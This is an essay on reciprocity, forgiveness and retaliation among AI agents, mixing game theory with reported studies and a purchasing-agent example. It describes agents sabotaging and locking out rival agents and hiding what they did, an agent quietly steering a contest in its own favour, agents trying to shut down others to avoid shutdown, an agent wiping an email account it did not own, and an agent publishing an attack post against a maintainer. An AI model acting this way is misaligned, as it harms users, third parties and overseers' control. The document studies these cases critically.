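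Qwen and its partner both cooperated in every round, so Qwen never had a defection to respond to, and we can learn little about reciprocity from its record. Gao and Raffo ran no statistical tests, and the models they used are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Still, their result fits the finding that models barely respond to the chance of another round, whereas people appear to consider whether they will meet their partner again.

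When partners keep changing, indirect reciprocity can replace direct reciprocity, and the usual model of it is the donor game. In each round the experimenter pairs players at random and assigns one as the donor. The donor can give up an amount c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit b. The recipient cannot return the favour, so a selfish donor who expects no further consequences gives nothing. But later donors may be able to see how a player acted as donor. Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring uses this record to give each player a score that rises when the player helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough.

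How good must the information be? Suppose that everyone else gives only to players not known to have refused, and that a donor learns of a refusal with probability q. Refusing saves c now and loses b later with probability q, so helping pays if qb > c, or

q > c / b.

If the recipient of a gift gains twice what the donor gives up, donors must learn of a refusal more than half the time. A supplier that is kind to small customers will receive favours from strangers' purchasing agents only if those agents learn of its kindness at least that often.

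A well-known weakness of image scoring is that it records whether a player helped but not whom it refused. A donor's score falls as much for refusing a known free rider as for refusing a consistent cooperator, so punishing bad conduct damages the punisher's own reputation. A better rule would excuse justified refusals, but donors would then also need to know the history of the players the recipient had previously helped or refused.

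In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of language models play the donor game over several generations. Agents could see how their recipient had recently behaved as a donor. After each generation, the higher-scoring agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous and finished with the highest scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to reduce another agent's, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this option to do better still.

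Results also varied between runs of the same model, possibly because the generosity of the first generation largely determined how later generations behaved. Each group consisted of a single model, so the results don't show how a generous population would cope with newcomers from another developer. All three models are several generations old. Cooperation changed substantially between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, and in the opposite direction between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, so the ranking of the three older models can't be used to predict how their successors would treat a stranger with a good reputation.

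## Retaliation, proportion and forgiveness between agents

In nearly all of these games, defection was deliberate, whereas slights in business are often accidents. Suppose the furniture maker orders 500 hinges and only 460 arrive. The supplier's agent may have held back 40 to fill a more profitable order, or someone in the warehouse may have miscounted. The purchasing agent sees the same short delivery either way, and has to decide how to treat the supplier next time.

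### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the supplier's agent defects by mistake in round two:

| Round | Supplier's agent | Purchasing agent | Points (supplier's agent first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
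| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

In round three, the purchasing agent copies the mistaken defection, while the supplier's agent copies the cooperation it received in round two. In round four, the supplier's agent defects and the purchasing agent cooperates. They keep alternating this way and never again cooperate in the same round. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

A second mistake can help or hurt. If the agent that is due to defect cooperates by accident, both are cooperating again. If the agent that is due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on and get 1 each. When mistakes are rare and the game is very long, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, for an average of

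½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points.

Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would score just as well. Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. Under grim trigger, a single mistake permanently reduces both players to 1 point a round.

*Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, lists several repairs to tit for tat. The simplest is tit for two tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. It ignores an isolated mistake, but it also never retaliates against a partner that deliberately defects every other round. Such a partner would collect 5, 3, 5, 3 and so on, averaging 4 points a round.

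### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with a fixed probability. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that the randomness lets a player be generous without being easy to exploit, because the partner can't predict which defections will go unpunished.

How generous can it afford to be? Call the forgiveness rate g. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in the first round. In the next round it is punished with probability 1 − g, and then gets 0 instead of 3. The defection doesn't pay as long as 2 ≤ 3 × (1 − g), which means

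g ≤ 1 − (5 − 3) / (3 − 0) = 1/3.

A partner that always defects gets 5 whenever generous tit-for-tat forgives and 1 whenever it does not. That averages 1 + 4g, which must not exceed the 3 points it could get by cooperating:

g ≤ (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

The smaller limit applies, so generous tit-for-tat can forgive at most one defection in three. After a mistake, two players who forgive at this rate will retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives.

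Punishment is proportionate at a forgiveness rate of 1/3, because the expected penalty of 2/3 × 3 = 2 points equals what the defector gained. A lighter penalty would make defecting profitable, and a heavier one would prolong feuds without being needed to deter anyone.

The calculation assumes that the game goes on indefinitely. If there is only a chance p of another round, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3p), which is about 26 per cent when p is 0.9 and zero when p is 2/3. Below 2/3, even tit-for-tat can be exploited. The limit also depends on how much cooperation is worth. If mutual cooperation earned 2.5 points instead of 3, the limit would be zero however long the game. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for games in which the players take turns, as buyers and sellers do. Forgiveness was essential when moves sometimes went wrong, but others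 could exploit it if cooperation was worth too little, and it failed in populations that exploiters dominated. According to *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012), unforgiving strategies earn less than forgiving ones as players become very patient and mistakes become rare.

A purchasing agent can vary the size of its response instead of choosing one at random. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studies players who choose any level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and can revise it until a deadline. Under grim trigger, players retaliated until the deadline after a single slip. Limited retaliation let players correct their mistakes and kept payoffs high.

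### Contrite tit-for-tat

A player using generous tit-for-tat forgives some of its partner's defections. Contrite tit-for-tat instead relies on the player that did wrong to make amends. Each player is in good or bad standing. A player falls into bad standing by defecting without cause and regains good standing by cooperating. A player using contrite tit-for-tat defects only when its own standing is good and its partner's is bad.

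This time, the same mistake in round two puts the supplier's agent in bad standing, so in round three it cooperates while the purchasing agent defects. Because that defection was provoked, the purchasing agent keeps its good standing and the supplier's agent does not retaliate. Both cooperate in round four. Over the two bad rounds, the supplier's agent gets 5 and then 0, and the purchasing agent gets 0 and then 5, so the victim recovers as much as the offender took. Each ends up 1 point short of what it would have earned from steady cooperation.

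This works only if both sides agree about what happened. Suppose the supplier shipped all 500 hinges and a courier lost a box. The purchasing agent records a defection and punishes it. The supplier's agent, whose records show a full shipment, treats the punishment as unprovoked and retaliates. Each agent records its own standing as good, so they take turns punishing each other, as two tit-for-tat players would. Generous tit-for-tat handles this better because it forgives without needing to know who was at fault.

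### How forgiving are current models?

Cooperation after a partner's defection is what Affonso calls forgiveness, and by that measure several leading models come nowhere near one in three. The table shows what their rates would mean for two identical players that always return cooperation and forgive at the given rate, after one of them has defected by mistake:

| | Forgiveness rate (per cent) | Average number of retaliations | Chance of making up within eight rounds (per cent) |
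|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat | 33.3 | 2 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 21 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 249 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.3 | 332 | 2 |

Affonso argues that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 per cent, typical of the Claude models, keep a single lapse from leading to permanent defection. That is true of a long game, but in a ten-round game, most retaliation set off by a lapse would continue until the last round.

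The measured rates may make the models look harsher than they would be towards an honest supplier. The rates include responses to partners that always defect, and forgiving those partners is pointless. Affonso also didn't mention mistakes in the rules given to the models, so they had no reason to suspect one. GPT-4 forgave more readily once Akata and colleagues had mentioned mistakes, so the furniture maker could tell its purchasing agent that warehouses sometimes miscount.

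### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Each move in the prisoner's dilemma is labelled "cooperate" or "defect", but in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, the agents had to work out what had happened to their work and why.

Each episode used three copies of the same Claude model, each running on its own virtual machine. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the same program, stored on a fourth machine, in a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, none knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

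The agents were only following their own instructions, but every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and began to sabotage their rivals', shutting down programs, cutting off access and disguising what they were doing. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the episodes went on.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. The rest were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still going after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Truces did not simply become more common as models became more capable, since Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5, according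 to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the results.

The 98 per cent refers only to how the episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made a truce. Anthropic observes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before settling anything constructively, and that more capable models can resort to force sooner.

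### How the agents made peace

Many of the truces came about after the agents told each other their goals and realised that they had been given conflicting orders and were not facing an enemy. They apologised in notes attached to their code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly". This is close to contrite tit-for-tat, but the agents also explained themselves, which resolved the disagreement about the facts that would have defeated that strategy on its own.

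In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see whose version of the program ran best. The Rust agent expected to win, and in its private reasoning called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that favoured it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

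*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that the power to decide whether the job was done had passed from the users to the agents. The three tasks were incompatible, so at least two users were bound to be disappointed whatever the agents did. But the complaint is right, because nobody asked the users whether speed was what they cared about, or whether they would rather have kept the program in Python than see it rewritten in someone else's language. The agents that stopped and called for a human rightly left that choice to the users.

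The same commentary calls the experiment a stress test, because Anthropic created the conflict and gave the agents full control of the machines. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but doesn't describe the case. All the agents were Claude models. The results show how such a conflict can unfold, but they don't show how often one will arise.

### Retaliation or zeal?

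Nearly everything the agents did to one another also helped them finish their own task. An agent with a strong drive to get its version running and no interest in payback would have had reason to do the same, so their behaviour is not clear evidence of negative reciprocity.

Other evidence suggests that agents do harm out of overeagerness to complete a task rather than in retaliation. In its system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic found that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to reach goals that users have set, even with no rival to provoke it. It does this somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* similarly attributes separate incidents in cybersecurity testing to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card,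 mentions Mythos agents that tried to shut down others sharing their resources to avoid being shut down themselves, which is pre-emption and needs no earlier injury. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, also treats the conflict over the program as a case of overeagerness.

Still, the agents' belief that others were obstructing them deliberately may have made them harsher than the task required. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this, because the slight, the rival and the obstacle to the task always came together. A better design would pull them apart:

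| Situation | An agent driven only by its task | An agent that retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled program, with no agent behind it, keeps overwriting the work | Does whatever stops the program | Does whatever stops the program |
| Another agent is about to start conflicting work but has done no harm yet | May sabotage it | Has no reason to harm it |
| Another agent overwrote the work, but the task is now finished and the other agent can't interfere again | Leaves it alone | Harms it, even at some cost |

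The third situation is the most informative. Experimenters could also vary whether the other agent acted deliberately or by accident. It matters that the interference can't happen again, because a deliberate act would otherwise be evidence of more to come, which a purely task-driven agent would also take seriously. They could also vary whether the two agents would meet later on another job, to distinguish strategic retaliation from intrinsic retaliation.

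I would expect today's models to show mostly zeal, but nobody appears to have run this test.

### Five ways to answer a slight

Whatever drove the agents in Anthropic's experiment, attacking was never their only option. The purchasing agent with 40 missing hinges has at least five.

The purchasing agent can ask for an explanation. Only this response can correct a false record, such as the one created by the courier who lost a box. It takes a message and perhaps a day's delay, and an honest supplier will usually send the missing hinges. But the supplier's agent may lie. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The scouts' reports overlapped, however, so a lie would eventually contradict a true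 report. A purchasing agent that is told about a miscount often has only the supplier's earlier deliveries to check the story against.

The agent can guard against a repetition, for instance by having someone count every box before it pays. Counting works against both theft and carelessness, so the agent doesn't have to decide which it was. But the furniture maker pays for the extra labour even when deliveries are complete, and counting doesn't recover the 40 hinges. Precautions can also look like aggression. When three agents are rewriting the same program, one that restores its own version overwrites another agent's. Developers face a related difficulty in training. Anderson describes a business simulation in which Claude models threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training them to withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8,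 after Anthropic removed that training and some business training.

The furniture maker can withdraw by ordering from someone else, which limits the loss and requires no proof of bad intent. But if the shortage was an accident, the furniture maker has given up a good supplier over 40 hinges, and the new one may miscount too. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent that withdrew ended its part in the conflict but left its user's task undone, and the most stubborn agent got the program.

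The agent can report the shortage to the furniture maker or, if the order went through an online marketplace, to the company that runs it. Someone with authority over both sides can see things that neither agent can, and where the agents' instructions conflict, only the people who gave those instructions can properly change them. But reports take up human attention, and people would stop reading them if agents reported every late parcel. An honest supplier could also lose its other customers over a mistaken accusation. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the surrounding system should be able to halt agents and call a human after repeated overwriting or conflicting instructions, instead of relying on the agents' judgement. The episodes in which agents fought first and apologised afterwards support that view.

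Retaliating might mean withholding payment for the 460 hinges that did arrive. This can deter the supplier's agent only if it recognises the punishment as a response to the shortage, can do something about the cause, and expects to deal with the furniture maker again. If the cause was a warehouse miscount, the agent can't fix it. An agent that keeps no memory between orders can't connect the punishment to the shortage or learn from it, although the people at the supplier might. Meanwhile the furniture maker risks a late fee, a legal dispute and a cycle of retaliation over a shortage that may not have been deliberate. Refusing to pay only for the 40 hinges that didn't arrive would carry almost none of that risk, and it would already take away whatever the supplier had gained by keeping them.

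## How agents should treat people who are kind or rude to them

Missing hinges cost the furniture maker money, and the tone of an email about them doesn't change the amount. Yet people find it hard not to reply in the same tone. The purchasing agent will deal with both friendly and rude people, and either may be the supplier's sales manager or the furniture maker's own owner.

The agent works for the owner and owes her careful work however she treats it. If it took less care because she swore at it, her customers would suffer too, including the café waiting for its cupboards. She would also probably never find out. A customer who snaps at a shop assistant can hear the coldness in the reply, but an invoice can look ordinary even when the agent has skipped a check. An angry message from the owner often means that something has gone wrong, so the agent should look for the fault.

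The agent owes the sales manager honesty and civility, but it does not work for him, and any generosity towards him is at the owner's expense. Agents can lose track of this. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report that twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to somebody else, whether it would respect her enough to keep a secret, and it agreed. She later pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. It asked her to confirm, although the account was not hers to give up, then reset the whole email account and lost access to its mail.

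### Does a model do better work for polite users?

One early result was the opposite of what reciprocity would predict. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each worded in five tones. The model got 80.8 per cent right when the wording was very polite and 84.8 per cent when it was very rude, a difference of two questions. A larger study with the same title (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) repeated the 50-question test and found almost no gap, with scores of 82.2 and 82.6 per cent.

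The larger study also used 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats ("If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you"). Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions with new wordings, and told them to write out their reasoning before answering. Each score is an average over ten runs, in per cent:

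| Model | Study | Flattery | Neutral | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2026 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| | July 2026 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2026 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| | July 2026 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | May 2026 | 78.1 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| | July 2026 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 60.5 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
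| | July 2026 | 86.8 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

In the May study, a threat lowered GPT-5 Nano's score by 11 percentage points, but in the July study it made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest under threat in May, but in July it scored lower under threat than with a neutral tone. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scores across the seven tones was 12.5 points in May and 3.0 in July. Having the models write out their reasoning probably explains much of the change, though the new wordings may also have contributed.

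Length varied more with tone, but the prompts also included different instructions about how to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 1,222 tokens (word fragments) on average after the neutral wording and 2,195 after the polite one. The neutral wording included a request for "the single letter" of the answer, the polite one an instruction to evaluate the question carefully, and the rude one an instruction not to give any extra text. A model that only followed these instructions would vary its length in much the same way. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts in business use drew about 14 more tokens than polite ones, which costs less than a fiftieth of a cent.

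Other researchers have also found that the effects of tone depend on the model. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), three models scored lower on very rude prompts than on neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and none of Gemini's were. In *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues used 1,500 prompts in three languages and found that the effect of politeness varied with the language as well as the model. Llama was the most sensitive, with a range of 11.5 per cent.

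### Tips and threats

Promises of money have little effect on how well current models perform. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as counting the zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Offering pay for correct answers had no detectable effect. The models were already perfect at addition, so no incentive could have improved their addition scores, but they solved only a quarter of the sudokus, which left plenty of room for extra effort to raise their scores.

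*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the prompt promised $1,000 or threatened punishment, the models reported more motivation and more often chose that task over another. The quality of their work, as rated by another language model, did not reliably improve, but it did reliably fall when the prompt called the task meaningless or futile. The futility prompt told the models there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction, so they may only have been following it.

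### Why a change in accuracy need not be reciprocity

In May, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 10 points after flattery, more than after insults or threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when someone threatened to destroy it. No form of repaying kindness with kindness explains both results.

Models also react to changes in wording that have no social meaning, so a drop in accuracy after a rude prompt need not be a sign of resentment. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each, beginning with either "Please" or "I order you". The choice could change accuracy on a single question by more than 60 points in either direction. Over the whole set these changes mostly cancelled out, and only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference, in favour of "Please" for GPT-4o Mini. Removing a sentence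 about how to format the answer had a larger effect, cutting the share of questions that the models got right every time by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o Mini.

Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that tone affects how much reasoning a model does, and that threats divert some of it to safety checks. They admit this is speculative. Their main evidence is that Flash-Lite's response times varied by up to 40 per cent between tones, which many other things could also explain.

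A test for reciprocity would have to separate hostile words from hostile treatment. One user could insult the model and then, in a later message, ask a plainly worded question. Another could paste in an equally insulting email from a supplier and ask the same question. If the model did worse only for the first user, and recovered after an apology, reciprocity would be a reasonable explanation. None of these studies appears to have made that comparison. They also all used short tasks, whereas an agent may work for hours.

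If a curt instruction makes an agent miss more errors, its owner gets worse work for a reason unrelated to the job. The developer should treat this as a fault, whatever the explanation.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up the code of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and a lasting memory. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, declined the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

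In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for declining an agent's code contribution to Matplotlib. The project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners, spending longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, which contained invented facts. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The agent later published an apology but left the attack up.

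The operator came forward anonymously six days later and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and had usually answered its questions with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding text suggests that a "not" is missing.

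Shambaugh published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and not to be an asshole. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent.

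The activity records only partly support him. Shambaugh found that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the post eight hours in. A person could not easily have done that, so software was almost certainly doing the work. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any time, and no outsider has seen the private logs. The operator's statement and the published personality file both come from someone with a reason to play down their own role.

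Shambaugh argues that whether the operator asked for the attack matters less than people assume, because either harassment has become easy to order or software has begun to attack people who obstruct it. This is a fair warning to the public. But if the operator did ask for the attack, the case is much weaker evidence of how agents respond to being turned down.

If the agent did act alone, its post could have come from either retaliation or zeal for the task, since pressure on Shambaugh might have got the code accepted. The same two motives could explain why the Claude agents sabotaged one another's programs. Even someone who favours returning harm for harm should agree that Shambaugh had not harmed the agent. He owed it nothing, and he had turned down an unrequested contribution under an existing policy. The agent could have asked whether a human could submit the change, or moved on to another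 project.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a later, milder case, in which an agent named Tom wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. Complaining about a decision can be legitimate, and people who think they were wrongly banned often do it. But an agent can write any number of complaints with almost no effort, while volunteers have to read and answer them in their spare time. A sensible rule would be for an agent to appeal once, through whatever process the site offers, and leave anything further to its operator.

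### Is ending a conversation retaliation?

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service when a user is persistently abusive or keeps demanding harmful material. Claude is supposed to do this only after attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, and not when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new conversation or edit an earlier message in the old one. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that abuse could harm, which it considers highly uncertain.

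Retaliation goes beyond what self-protection needs. By that standard, a model that leaves a conversation with a rude user is not retaliating, because the inconvenience to the user is small and ends as soon as they open a new chat. A retaliating model would make the penalty last, perhaps by giving worse answers the next day.

When Claude leaves an abusive conversation, it protects itself only if abuse can harm it. In that case, leaving stops the harm with about as little inconvenience to the user as possible. Otherwise, the feature is closer to a house rule, like a library's right to ask a shouting visitor to leave. The rule might still do some good by discouraging the habit of abuse, although a user who can return at once has little reason to change.

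The case for leaving is much weaker when an agent is halfway through a job. If the owner swears at her purchasing agent while it is placing an order, stopping immediately could leave her with hinges ordered twice or not at all. The agent should finish the current step, or at least record what remains, before it stops. It has more freedom with an abusive sales manager. It can end the exchange and pass the matter to a person at the furniture maker, as long as this doesn't lose the owner a deal she would have wanted to keep.

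### How people treat machines

People treat machines somewhat differently from how they treat one another. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants in Osaka bargain over 100 points for ten rounds. The first player proposed a split. If the second player refused, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final offer. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing. Each refusal also reduced the value of the first player's points to 60 per cent and the second player's to 40 per cent.

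Two purely selfish players would settle at once, with the first offering the second 16 of the 100 points. After two refusals, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would then be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36. In the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60, which is worth the same to the first player (0.6 × 60 = 36), and would keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the second player after one refusal, so the second player would accept an opening offer of 16.

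A third of the participants played other people and a third played GPT-5.4, knowing that its points went to nobody. The rest also played GPT-5.4, but there was an even chance that a participant would be paid what an AI had earned against somebody else:

| | Human opponent | AI, points go to nobody | AI, points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by participants | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
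| Equal splits offered, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that participants accepted (per cent) | 85.3 | 86.0 | 97.6 |

People offered the machine less than they offered one another. They were not significantly more generous when a person might receive the machine's points, but they were much less willing to refuse a poor offer. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points, and participants could not gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 after a refusal. They still refused 18 of the machine's offers when its points went to nobody, but only 3 when a person might receive them. Participants were willing to give up points to punish a machine, but mostly not when a person might lose points as a result.

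Another possible reading is that some participants thought refusing would hurt their own pay. Fu and colleagues told them that their payment might depend on an AI's earnings but, to avoid steering them, did not say outright that the machine's points might go to someone else. Each column is also based on the repeated choices of only 26 people.

Karpus and colleagues reported a similar pattern in their 2021 paper *Algorithm Exploitation*. Across nine experiments with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less with a machine than with a person and were more willing to take advantage of it. Distrust can't explain this, because they expected the machine to be about as cooperative as a person. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier (2026) points to another experiment, in which people playing a number-guessing game expected language models to be both rational and inclined to cooperate.

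### Should agents be less accommodating?

These results suggest an argument for tougher agents. People take more from a cooperative machine than from a cooperative person, and whoever the machine represents bears the loss. An agent that is as obliging as a human buyer will therefore get worse terms, so it should be less obliging.

The first two steps have some support, though in Osaka the gap was only 3.5 points out of 100. The conclusion doesn't follow, because toughness can also leave the agent worse off. GPT-5.4 refused 41 of the participants' 260 opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have left it worse off than accepting. On average it then offered the person about 58 points and kept 42, which were worth only about 17 after the delay. It also had no memory between rounds, so it could not learn whether refusing helped. A purchasing agent that bargained like this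 would lose its owner money for the sake of a principle.

An easier remedy is to tell people who the agent is working for. If a supplier thinks of the agent as a machine with nothing to lose, a brief, truthful statement that a small furniture maker pays the bill may change how the supplier behaves. The Osaka results give this limited support, since having a human beneficiary reduced refusals but did not raise offers.

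When the agent needs to be firm, it should respond to what people do rather than to their tone. A late delivery, a false invoice or an unreasonable price harms the furniture maker, and the agent can respond as it would to a short shipment, with measures ranging from asking for an explanation to buying elsewhere. A sneer does very little harm. If the rude supplier has better hinges at a better price, it should get the order, and if the charming one keeps sending short boxes, someone should check its deliveries.

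Tone is also a poor basis for charging people more or less. It is easy to fake, and people already talk agents into giveaways, so if an agent gave discounts for warmth, people would soon act warm to get them. What sounds curt in one language may also be ordinary in another, so a supplier writing in a second language could get a worse price because its phrasing seemed rude.

Some words count as actions. A threat to withhold a shipment is a negotiating move, however polite, and abuse aimed at the furniture maker's warehouse staff harms people whom the agent's principal has a duty to protect. Hostility can also be evidence that a dispute is coming, which is a reason to keep better records. Friendly words likewise differ from helpful actions. The agent can answer a friendly email with a friendly email, which harms no one, and save any financial favour for a supplier that has done something like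 waiving the late fee in March.

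## Concessions and fair offers in negotiations and marketplaces

Almost every negotiation includes a concession that looks like a favour. Suppose the supplier asks £3.00 a hinge, the purchasing agent bids £2.00, and the supplier comes down to £2.90. Many people would feel they ought to raise their bid a little in return, and negotiators call such a raise a reciprocal concession. But the supplier has not given anything away yet, because if the talks broke down now, it would be no worse off for having lowered its price. The March waiver, by contrast, left it £200 poorer whatever happened next.

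A concession is part of bargaining over a price, and it creates no debt. It gives some evidence of where the other side will settle, and answering it with a concession may encourage another. An agent that treats a price cut as a kindness may reward the supplier for a discount from an arbitrary starting price.

### Why matching concessions rewards an extreme opening

Suppose the agent raises its bid by 10p every time the supplier lowers its price by 10p. After five such exchanges they meet at £2.50, halfway between the opening offers. If the supplier opens at s and the agent at b, matching always leads to

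price = ½ (s + b).

Each extra 10p on the supplier's opening price therefore adds 5p to the final price. For an order of 500 hinges:

| Supplier opens at | Agent opens at | They meet at | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3.00 | £2.00 | £2.50 | £1,250 |
| £3.40 | £2.00 | £2.70 | £1,350 |
| £3.40 | £1.60 | £2.50 | £1,250 |

Both sides have a reason to exaggerate. If they exaggerate equally, the price stays the same, but more deals may fail. Suppose the furniture maker can pay at most £2.75 and its agent opens at £2.00. If the supplier opens above £3.50, the agent has to refuse the midpoint, even if the supplier would have sold at £2.30.

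The agent could instead concede less than the supplier does. If it raises its offer by 5p for every 10p the supplier cuts, the two sides meet at £2.33. But if the supplier follows the same rule, they never meet. A 20p cut by the supplier brings a 10p rise from the agent, which brings a 5p cut, and so on. These moves add up to 40p, which leaves 60p of the original £1.00 gap.

An agent does better to judge offers by a standard from outside the negotiation. If it knows that rival suppliers charge about £2.40, it can bargain from that figure and ignore the opening price.

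Language models can split the difference when they negotiate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace where Claude agents traded people's belongings, one agent asked $75 for an old folding bike. The buyer's agent proposed to "meet in the middle at $55", which would have been the middle only if it had already bid $35. The seller's agent suggested splitting the remaining difference, and they settled on $65. If the buyer's agent had bid $45 instead, splitting the difference would have given $60.

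### Trading one concession for another

When a deal has several terms, exchanging concessions can leave both sides better off. Suppose that shipping a week later would save the supplier £80 and cost the furniture maker £20. If the furniture maker's agent accepts the later date in return for £50 off the price, each side gains £30. If it accepts the later date without asking for a discount, the supplier gains £80 and the furniture maker loses £20. To make the trade, the agent has to know what the other side values and ask for something in return.

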